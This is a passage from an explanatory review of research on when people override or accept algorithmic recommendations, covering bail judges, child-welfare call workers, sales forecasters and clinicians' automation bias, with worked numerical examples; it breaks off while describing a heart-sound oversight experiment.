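Lee and colleagues conclude that which of the two scores the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the university admitted so few people. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, it admitted about 4.0 per cent of those shown with the lower score and 4.4 per cent of those shown with the higher one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out small effects, but the interval also includes effects that are not small. At its upper end, showing the higher score would raise an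 applicant's 4 per cent chance of admission by about a quarter.

Admission rates also rose steadily with the displayed score. The scores and decisions alone can't establish that officers were following the machine, because they may simply have read the same applications and reached similar judgements. The experiment also doesn't show whether officers ignored the score, or gave it weight but treated a difference of a point or two as noise.

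### Decisions that nobody reviews

A card issuer's fraud system typically approves or blocks a payment while the customer waits, before any employee has looked at it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's system handles a million payments a day and blocks 2,000. Staff review 200 of the blocks after customers complain, and reverse 100. The override rate is then 0.01 per cent of all payments and 5 per cent of all blocks, but 50 per cent of the reviewed blocks, so staff who handle complaints could honestly report that the machine is wrong half the time.

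The claim that people seldom accept a machine's answer unchanged is false for systems like this one, and for the overnight stock orders that Fisher described to Little. The bank's managers accepted the system as a whole when they decided to run it without reviewers. Organisations are presumably most willing to do without reviewers when the machine is reliable, or when its mistakes are easy to reverse. If so, reviewers remain for the decisions where people had more reason to expect disagreement, and override rates from those decisions would overstate how often people reject machines' answers in general.

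### Watching a model make mistakes

It is hard to tell from hospital and warehouse records whether people rejected a recommendation because it was bad or because they dislike machines. In a laboratory, researchers know how good the model is and can vary what people learn about it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such studies with 2,367 participants in all.

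In the first study, 361 people predicted how successful real business-school students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. They had eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model used the same data. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how each compared with the truth. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more forecasts would depend entirely on the model's forecasts or entirely on their own.

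Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, and for 610 of them the model's errors were smaller on average. This group was still among the least likely to choose the model.

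Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern with a second task, in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the first, smaller study, the effect could have been due to chance among people who had seen the model do better (*p* = 0.11), but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036 participants.

Confidence ratings suggest that people turn down a model's forecasts because they lose confidence in it after seeing its mistakes. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. The model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, which is a fair reason to think less of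 it, but people who made their own forecasts alongside it missed by about 27.

### Room to adjust

Participants in these studies had to take all of the model's forecasts or none, a choice that few planners face. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and let some of them change the model's forecasts. They told participants that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not change its forecasts, 32 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 76 per cent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

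A further study, with 816 participants, varied how much they could change:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Changing a forecast by two percentiles can do little to improve it when it is typically off by 17.5 percentiles. People seem to have valued having some say in the result, even when their changes could hardly affect its accuracy.

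This finding complicates the practitioners' explanation that people change a plan because the model has left something out. Here the participants had the same facts about the students as the model, and those who chose to use it still changed its forecasts. A planner who moves three jobs out of fifty may likewise want the plan to feel like her own.

People who could make small changes also forecast better than those who could make none, mainly because more of them used the model. Larger changes removed that benefit. In another study, with 1,040 people and the airline task, some participants could replace ten of the model's twenty forecasts. Of these, 77 per cent chose the model, compared with 47 per cent of people who could change nothing, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Sele and Chugunova (2024) likewise found that involving a person increased the use of automated recommendations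 but reduced accuracy.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. The researchers measured how far people moved:

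weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. On average, people gave a weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 after the algorithm's advice and 149 after other people's. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to advice from other people.

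In another experiment, 403 people chose whose forecast would determine their bonus in the airline task. Eighty-eight per cent chose the algorithm's forecast when the alternative was another participant's, and 66 per cent chose it when the alternative was their own.

Logg and colleagues reconcile these results with the earlier ones by pointing out that their own participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. The 2018 airline study also fits this explanation. The researchers told participants the model's average error, and only 47 per cent then chose a model they could not change. The two airline experiments differed in other ways, including the number of forecasts and the pay, so the comparison is only suggestive.

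Whether people accept a machine's recommendation also depends on the alternative. People tend to discount advice from anyone and to overrate their own judgement, so a planner who rejects a machine's schedule in favour of her own may still trust the machine more than she trusts her colleagues. Even in the experiment that introduced the term "algorithm appreciation", where people preferred the algorithm's advice to other people's, they gave it a weight of 0.45, which means they moved less than halfway from their own first guess towards the algorithm's answer.

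Experience seems to make people less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in American national security, many of whom made forecasts at work. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the public forecast better with advice from an algorithm, because the professionals largely disregarded it. Planners and doctors are more like those professionals than like online volunteers, but a study of 70 professionals can't show that experts in general resist machines.

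### Teachers and the harsh grade

An experiment found that schoolteachers deferred slightly more to a machine than to a colleague, but only when the grade was too harsh. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. In one version four answers were right, so the 5 was too harsh and should have been an 8. In the other only one was right, so the 5 was too generous and should have been a 2. Teachers read either that a colleague had given the 5 or that an algorithm had, and then entered the grade they thought fair.

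| Average distance from the fair grade | Teachers told a colleague gave the 5 | Teachers told an algorithm gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair grade 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Fair grade 2 (the 5 is too generous) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The difference for the generous grade could easily be chance. For the harsh grade, Goulas and colleagues report that the algorithm label made the distance 22 per cent larger in a regression that adjusts for teachers' characteristics, fields and counties. The simple averages in the table differ by 14 per cent. Either way, the effect is a fraction of a point. Teachers missed the fair grade by well over a point under both labels, although they could have worked it out by counting the right answers. The 5 already on the page seems to have affected them more than its source did.

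According to the paper, teachers let a strict algorithm's grade stand because the algorithm looks competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own grade, and in both versions they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger or more confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

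The same teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work, at −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. Yet they did not correct the harsh grade more readily when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, so an organisation that relied on a survey of their attitudes might have predicted their behaviour wrongly.

### What people never see after an override

*Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows how checking results can fail to correct a person's mistaken distrust of a machine, even if she learns sensibly from everything she sees. In the paper's model, she supervises a machine through a series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She starts out unsure which of them is the better judge and revises her view as results come in, but she sees a result only if she acts. If she decides against a biopsy,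 she doesn't find out whether the disease was there.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine recommends a biopsy for 100 patients, and the doctor agrees in 60 cases and overrides it in the other 40. The 60 biopsies find disease in 45 patients, but she can't use them to compare her judgment with the machine's, because the two agreed every time. She would need results from the other 40 patients, and she didn't biopsy them. If 30 of them have the disease, the machine was right about most of them, but she has no results to learn this from. She does get a result when the machine advises against a biopsy and she performs one anyway. However many patients she sees, her biopsy results will cover only the disagreements in which she favored the biopsy.

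De Véricourt and Gurkan find that such a person may never learn whether the machine is better than she is. In that case, she keeps consulting it and regularly overriding it, however many cases she sees. She may also wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. Both outcomes can occur without any dislike of algorithms, so a long record of overrides by an experienced doctor is weak evidence that experience has taught her to distrust the machine.

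A bank that blocks a payment has the same problem, since it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent unless the customer gets in touch. One remedy is to follow the machine in some randomly chosen cases and see what happens. That is easy to justify for a £20 payment, but much harder for a biopsy that the doctor believes the patient does not need. Sales forecasts don't require such a test, because the sales figures arrive whether or not the planner changed the forecast. If the company has kept the machine's version, she can check both against the actual sales.

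## Whether human overrides improve the decision

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer checks every one. She overrides half of the 100 wrong decisions, correcting 50, and a tenth of the 900 right ones, making 90 wrong. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 860, even though she is five times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one.

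An override of a yes-or-no answer either corrects an error or creates one. If all errors cost the same, overrides help only when more than half of them are correct, and here only 50 of 140 are. Let *p* be the share of answers the machine gets right, *a* the chance that the reviewer overrides a right answer, and *b* the chance that she overrides a wrong one. She improves the total if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pa*, which means that

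*b*/*a* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

For a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. For a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, the figure is 99. Here is the same reviewer with four different machines:

| Machine's right answers, out of 1,000 | Right answers she spoils | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers after her review |
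|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 70 | 150 | 780 |
| 800 | 80 | 100 | 820 |
| 900 | 90 | 50 | 860 |
| 990 | 99 | 5 | 896 |

If an organisation improves its machine but keeps the same review procedure, the review can therefore start to make decisions worse overall, even though the reviewer is no worse at her job. In practice *a* and *b* would probably change too, because she might learn to intervene less, or the better machine's remaining errors might be harder to spot.

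The threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose all 1,000 answers say that a patient needs no scan, and 900 are right. A mistaken override now leads to an unnecessary scan, while an accepted error leaves a disease undetected. If one missed disease is as bad as three unnecessary scans, the reviewer's 50 corrections prevent as much harm as 150 unnecessary scans would do, and her mistaken overrides lead to only 90. Her overrides do more good than harm as long as more than a quarter of them are correct.

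### Why courts are hard to study

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with the help of a risk score. To count how often judges are right or wrong to override the score, a researcher needs to know what each defendant would do if released. Courts can observe this only for defendants who are released, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss his court date. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem. Doctors face the same problem when they decide against a biopsy, because they don't see what it would have shown.

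Leaving out the missing cases can bias the comparison. If an algorithm would release 100 people and a judge detains the 20 she considers most dangerous, the outcomes of the other 80 may make the algorithm's choices look safer than they were. Judges also differ in how many people they release. A judge who frees only the half of defendants she considers safest will see little misconduct, even if she is worse at judging risk than a colleague who frees nine in ten. Judges may also have aims other than reducing risk, so an override is not necessarily a failed prediction.

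In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) chose a setting that reduces these problems. In the large mid-Atlantic city they studied, the law directs bail judges to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime). Judges may consider other facts about a defendant only if they bear on that risk. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

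Judges work rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges is close to random. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release just over 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7 per cent if judges released everybody.

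They then repeated the exercise using only defendants whose risk scores fell below a given cut-off. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below that cut-off and nobody above it, as the algorithm would. At the algorithm's own cut-off, which would release just over 80 per cent of defendants, the estimated rate was 13.8 per cent. With estimates for a range of cut-offs, the researchers could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

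### Ninety per cent of the judges

The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The misconduct rate among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10 per cent did better, though a judge who did worse overall may still have been right in many individual cases.

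Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 41 to 97 per cent. It depends on how the people in jail would have behaved if released. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everybody had been released is 14.7 per cent, which implies a rate of about 9 per cent for the people in jail, well below the rate for those the judges thought safe enough to release. But the implied rate would be about 20 per cent at one end of the 95 per cent interval for the 14.7 per cent estimate, and below zero, which is impossible, at the other.

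The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable. The result was similar when the researchers extended the line in other ways, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. When they weighted offences by their cost to society, in case the judges were concentrating on the most serious ones, 91 per cent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points.

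### What the better judges did

The judges most likely to have beaten the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others. They had similar politics and years of experience, and they gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, such as prior arrests and probation status. Only a background in law enforcement clearly predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

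To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the other judges did worse than theirs. Both groups evidently used information the algorithm didn't have, but it helped only the better judges.

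Most of that information was in the report each judge received. In this court, judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Besides the score, the report described the charges in detail and recorded whether the defendant had a telephone number, where he lived, and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

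The weaker judges also released fewer unrelated defendants after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Their release rate for those defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. When the researchers asked judges to rank the factors behind a decision to set monetary bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

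Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from how they treated the people they released. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on monetary bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous. The algorithm could recommend regular check-ins but not counselling.

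Judges' performance was fairly stable over time. Among 54 judges with enough cases, the correlation between performance in the first and second halves of their caseloads was 0.64 after the researchers allowed for chance, so the better judges were probably not just lucky. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which ones the court should leave free to override.

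### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial is another way to address the missing outcomes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received a score and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA estimates risk from a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history. The recommendation was either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) describe the trial as the first, to their knowledge, to randomise cases to study how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

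Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of the 948 cases in which the judge could see it. That looks like a high rate of acceptance, but the decision also matched in 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases in which the judge could not see it. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for a difference of only 5.6 percentage points. Their counts give the following rates of disagreement:

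| PSA recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |

The right-hand column resembles the 12 and 54 per cent that Angelova and colleagues found in a different city with a different tool. Most of the disagreement existed before the judge saw any recommendation, so an override rate overstates the judge's resistance to the machine. Recommendations can have larger effects than they did here. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

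Randomisation lets researchers compare error rates without knowing what everyone would have done. In an invented example with two groups of 100 defendants, a judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The judge gives 80 signature bonds in each group. Of those 80 people, 60 behave in the group without recommendations and 64 in the group with them. The number in each group who would behave on a signature bond, *N*, is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average.

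Errors without recommendations: 20 + (*N* − 60) = *N* − 40.

Errors with recommendations: 16 + (*N* − 64) = *N* − 48.

The recommendations prevented eight errors, whatever *N* is. In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's error rate was essentially the same with and without the PSA. Seeing the recommendation changed how often the judge agreed with it by a net of about one case in 18, so it could not change the error rate much in either direction.

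The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers could calculate limits on how well it would have done. For missed court dates and for new violent crime, following the PSA in every case would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made. It would too often have imposed cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble.

A difference in thresholds may explain why this result appears to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with its own, stricter threshold. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. A tool can be better than a judge at ranking people from safest to most dangerous and still make more errors because its designers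 chose the wrong threshold. If that is what happened in Dane County, the judge's lenient overrides were correcting for the threshold, and the county could have done the same by changing it. The tools, the places and the definitions of error also differed, so we cannot tell from the two studies how much of the gap the threshold explains.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse. Their paper dates from October 2024, and language models have changed so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

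### Judges with other aims

Sentencing law gives judges several aims, unlike bail law in the mid-Atlantic city, which gave them one. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing some people convicted of felonies. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences than before and those with low scores received shorter ones, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This is partly because young people score high, as they reoffend more often, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

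A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high risk score is wrong to override the score if the only aim is to prevent crime. But she may agree entirely with the score and still depart from it because she holds a 19-year-old less responsible for what he did. Data on reoffending can show how much additional crime results from leniency towards the young, which a legislature might want to know, but not which view of punishment is right.

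*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The tools themselves are only moderately accurate. One review it cites found that six pretrial tools had an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This is roughly the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tools therefore make many errors that a judge could correct if she could identify them. But *Man and Machine* points out that a judge sees irrelevant details that stick in the mind as well as useful facts that the tool lacks.

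Parole presents a different difficulty, because an override can change the outcome being predicted. In Georgia, an algorithm recommends how closely to supervise someone leaving prison, and the parole officer can choose a stricter or looser level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 cases near the boundaries between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended in 15 per cent of these cases and looser supervision in 11 per cent. They estimated that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that the looser ones had no significant effect.

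Officers may have recognised dangerous people whose risk the algorithm had underestimated. Or closer supervision may reduce reoffending for anyone near the boundary, in which case officers could have chosen people at random and achieved the same fall. The overrides that loosened supervision are in some ways more encouraging, because they appear to have saved officers' time without measurable harm. The paper is a draft, and Powell works for the state department that supervises parole.

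### When the score is wrong

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides stronger evidence that people can catch a machine's errors. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, that estimated the risk to the children. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

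The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs into the model, often by recording a zero where a family had a history, so some of the scores workers saw were too high and some were too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with what workers had seen and done. The fault made it possible to study how workers respond to wrong scores, whereas an ethics board would probably not approve an experiment that deliberately gave false scores to people handling reports of child abuse.

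The call workers had noticed many of the cases that the system underrated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but for only 15 per cent of the rest. The call workers seem to have found families who needed help, and were doing more than reproducing the corrected model's scores.

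They were less good at catching scores that were too high. They overrode the label, and did not investigate, in 34 per cent of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 43 per cent of those labelled so by mistake. They could therefore tell mistaken labels from correct ones somewhat, but they were far from the nine-to-one ratio they would need with a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, if all errors were equally bad. Some of the mistaken labels belonged to families just below the threshold, and investigating them may well have been reasonable.

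De-Arteaga and colleagues define an error as a difference between the displayed score and the recalculated one, so the hotline study tests whether people notice faulty inputs. That is probably easier than noticing that a correctly calculated prediction will turn out wrong. The call workers could look up the original records, and they had learned to assess cases before the tool existed. If the records showed three earlier investigations but the score seemed to reflect none, a worker could see that something was wrong. By contrast, a bail judge who disagrees with a correctly calculated score has to predict better than a model fitted to thousands of earlier defendants.

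New staff might not do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool arrives will learn to read the records for themselves. They also suggest that showing workers the inputs behind the score could have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded them that they no longer needed to open the records.

### Sales forecasts and spare parts

Research on sales forecasts largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes in court research. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could change a computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Their upward changes were more often in the wrong direction, which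 suggests a bias towards optimism.

A planner who makes a large adjustment probably knows something specific, such as that a customer has cancelled an order. A small adjustment may reflect only a feeling that the figure looks a little low. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people liked being able to change a forecast by even two percentiles. In a company, that preference could produce thousands of small changes that take up time and make the forecasts slightly worse. A company that finds its own small adjustments don't help could stop making them.

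Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. The merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products.

This pattern makes sense if the tool learns from past sales. A part for a five-year-old car has a long sales record, and a merchant probably knows little that isn't reflected in it. A part for a new model has little sales history, so a merchant who knows how many of those cars are on the road has useful information that the record lacks. The average effect of overrides at this retailer would have been a poor guide for either kind of product. Allowing all overrides cost the company money on products that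 weren't growing, but forbidding them would have sacrificed the merchants' advantage on those that were.

Angelova and colleagues cite similarly mixed evidence from hiring and medicine. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. This is only weak evidence that expertise justifies departing from guidelines, since the doctors may just have been more confident.

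### Averaging when one should add

A planner with private information can still waste it. Suppose a program forecasts sales of 100 tyres next week. Without looking at the program's forecast, the planner would expect 80 in a normal week, but she knows of a promotion that the program has no data on and expects it to add 40, so her own forecast is 120. She averages the two forecasts and orders 110, only 10 more than the program's forecast.

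If the program is better than she is at forecasting a normal week, she should have kept its 100 and added 40 for the promotion, giving 140. Averaging makes the order 30 tyres too low, for two reasons. It counts only half of the promotion, which removes 20 tyres, and it moves the program's estimate of normal demand halfway towards her own poorer one, which lowers the order by another 10. In a week with no promotion, she would average 100 and 80 and order 90, although she had no reason to depart from the program's forecast.

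In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe naïve advice-weighting, in which a person gives an algorithm's forecast the same weight whether or not she has information the algorithm lacks. She therefore follows the algorithm too closely when her information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't. In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. They tended to weight the predictions this way, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

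This account of mistaken overrides is more specific than algorithm aversion. The planner who orders 110 treats the program's forecast as a second opinion on the whole question, although the forecast covers only part of it. She neither distrusts the program nor defers to it. Her record would show a moderate adjustment in the right direction, but the order would still be 30 tyres short.

Averaging is sometimes sensible. If the planner's estimate of 80 rests on evidence that the program lacks, such as a recent conversation with several garages, the best guess for a normal week may lie between 80 and 100, and she should add the effect of the promotion to that. Her agreement or disagreement with the program adds little if both estimates rest on the same sales records. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who combine private information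 and AI advice imperfectly. In the model, the benefit of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also deals with correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent and so counting it twice.

People make better adjustments if they know what the algorithm has already taken into account. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25 per cent. A planner who sees that the inputs include last year's sales but not promotions knows to adjust for promotions and has less reason to correct for last year's sales. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34 per cent.

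Adding private information in full makes it more important that the information is correct. If head office has cancelled the promotion without telling the planner, and the program's 100 is exactly right, the planner who averaged has ordered 10 tyres too many and the one who added has ordered 40 too many.

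## When people accept answers that are wrong

The record looks the same whether the accepted answer was right or wrong, so people may discover a mistake only when a patient gets worse or a customer's tyres don't arrive. Automation bias is why people accept errors they had the evidence to catch.

Hospital software often interprets electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of tracings that such software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians could have checked the label against the tracing, but they accepted it in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

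### How a wrong answer gets accepted

If a screen shows a doctor the answer "normal" before she listens to a recording of a child's heart, that answer becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to move too little. The 5 already on the page seems to have had this effect on the Greek teachers whom Goulas and colleagues studied.

The anchor also affects what she looks for. Someone who believes a heart is normal tends to notice what fits that belief and to stop listening sooner. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for evidence to confirm it, an effect reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. An abnormal result usually leads to more tests, which can expose a mistake, but after a normal result the patient goes home.

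If she doubts the machine's answer, acting on that doubt takes more work and carries more risk than agreeing. She has to replay the recording, may have to explain herself in writing, and takes the blame alone if the machine turns out to be right. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on a system.

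Each of these steps is plausible, but most experiments record only people's final answers, so they can show that people followed wrong advice but not which step caused it.

### False alarms and missing alarms

Software that checks prescriptions can mislead a doctor into two kinds of error. The doctor makes a commission error by cancelling a safe prescription because of a false warning, and an omission error by signing a dangerous one because the software gave no warning.

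*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent compared with working without the software, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than they did without it, and most of the missed errors were serious. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, but the difference was clear only when participants were interrupted during simple tasks.

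On these figures, if all errors were equally serious, the software would still reduce errors overall as long as it was right in more than about 60 per cent of tasks. Automation bias is therefore not enough reason to remove a decision aid. But omission errors are easy to overlook, because an override rate counts only how people responded to alerts and leaves out, for example, prescriptions that should have triggered an alert but didn't.

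### Reliable machines and unpractised people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how people who monitor automatic equipment can lose the skills they need to take over from it. An operator who takes over an industrial process needs manual skill to steady it and knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced again when she has to take over. She usually takes over because something has failed, which makes the job harder than normal.

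As a machine improves, the people who check its answers get less practice at catching errors. Suppose a doctor reviews 50 cases a week. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, she sees an error about every two weeks. If it is wrong once in 1,000, she sees one about every 20 weeks and has much less reason to expect it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift.

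Recent evidence from medicine fits Bainbridge's argument. *Automated versus human scoring of the Rey-Osterrieth Complex Figure Test* cites a study of several medical centres in which endoscopists who routinely used AI to find polyps became worse at colonoscopies done without it. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the decline.

Skill offers some protection against accepting wrong answers, but it is far from complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

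| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that checked its staff only on those cases would find that experience made little difference.

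### Forty heart sounds

The mammogram readers saw occasional errors from a system that otherwise worked. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when a system begins to fail altogether. After reading that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the AI's recommendations to be right 90 per cent of the time in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

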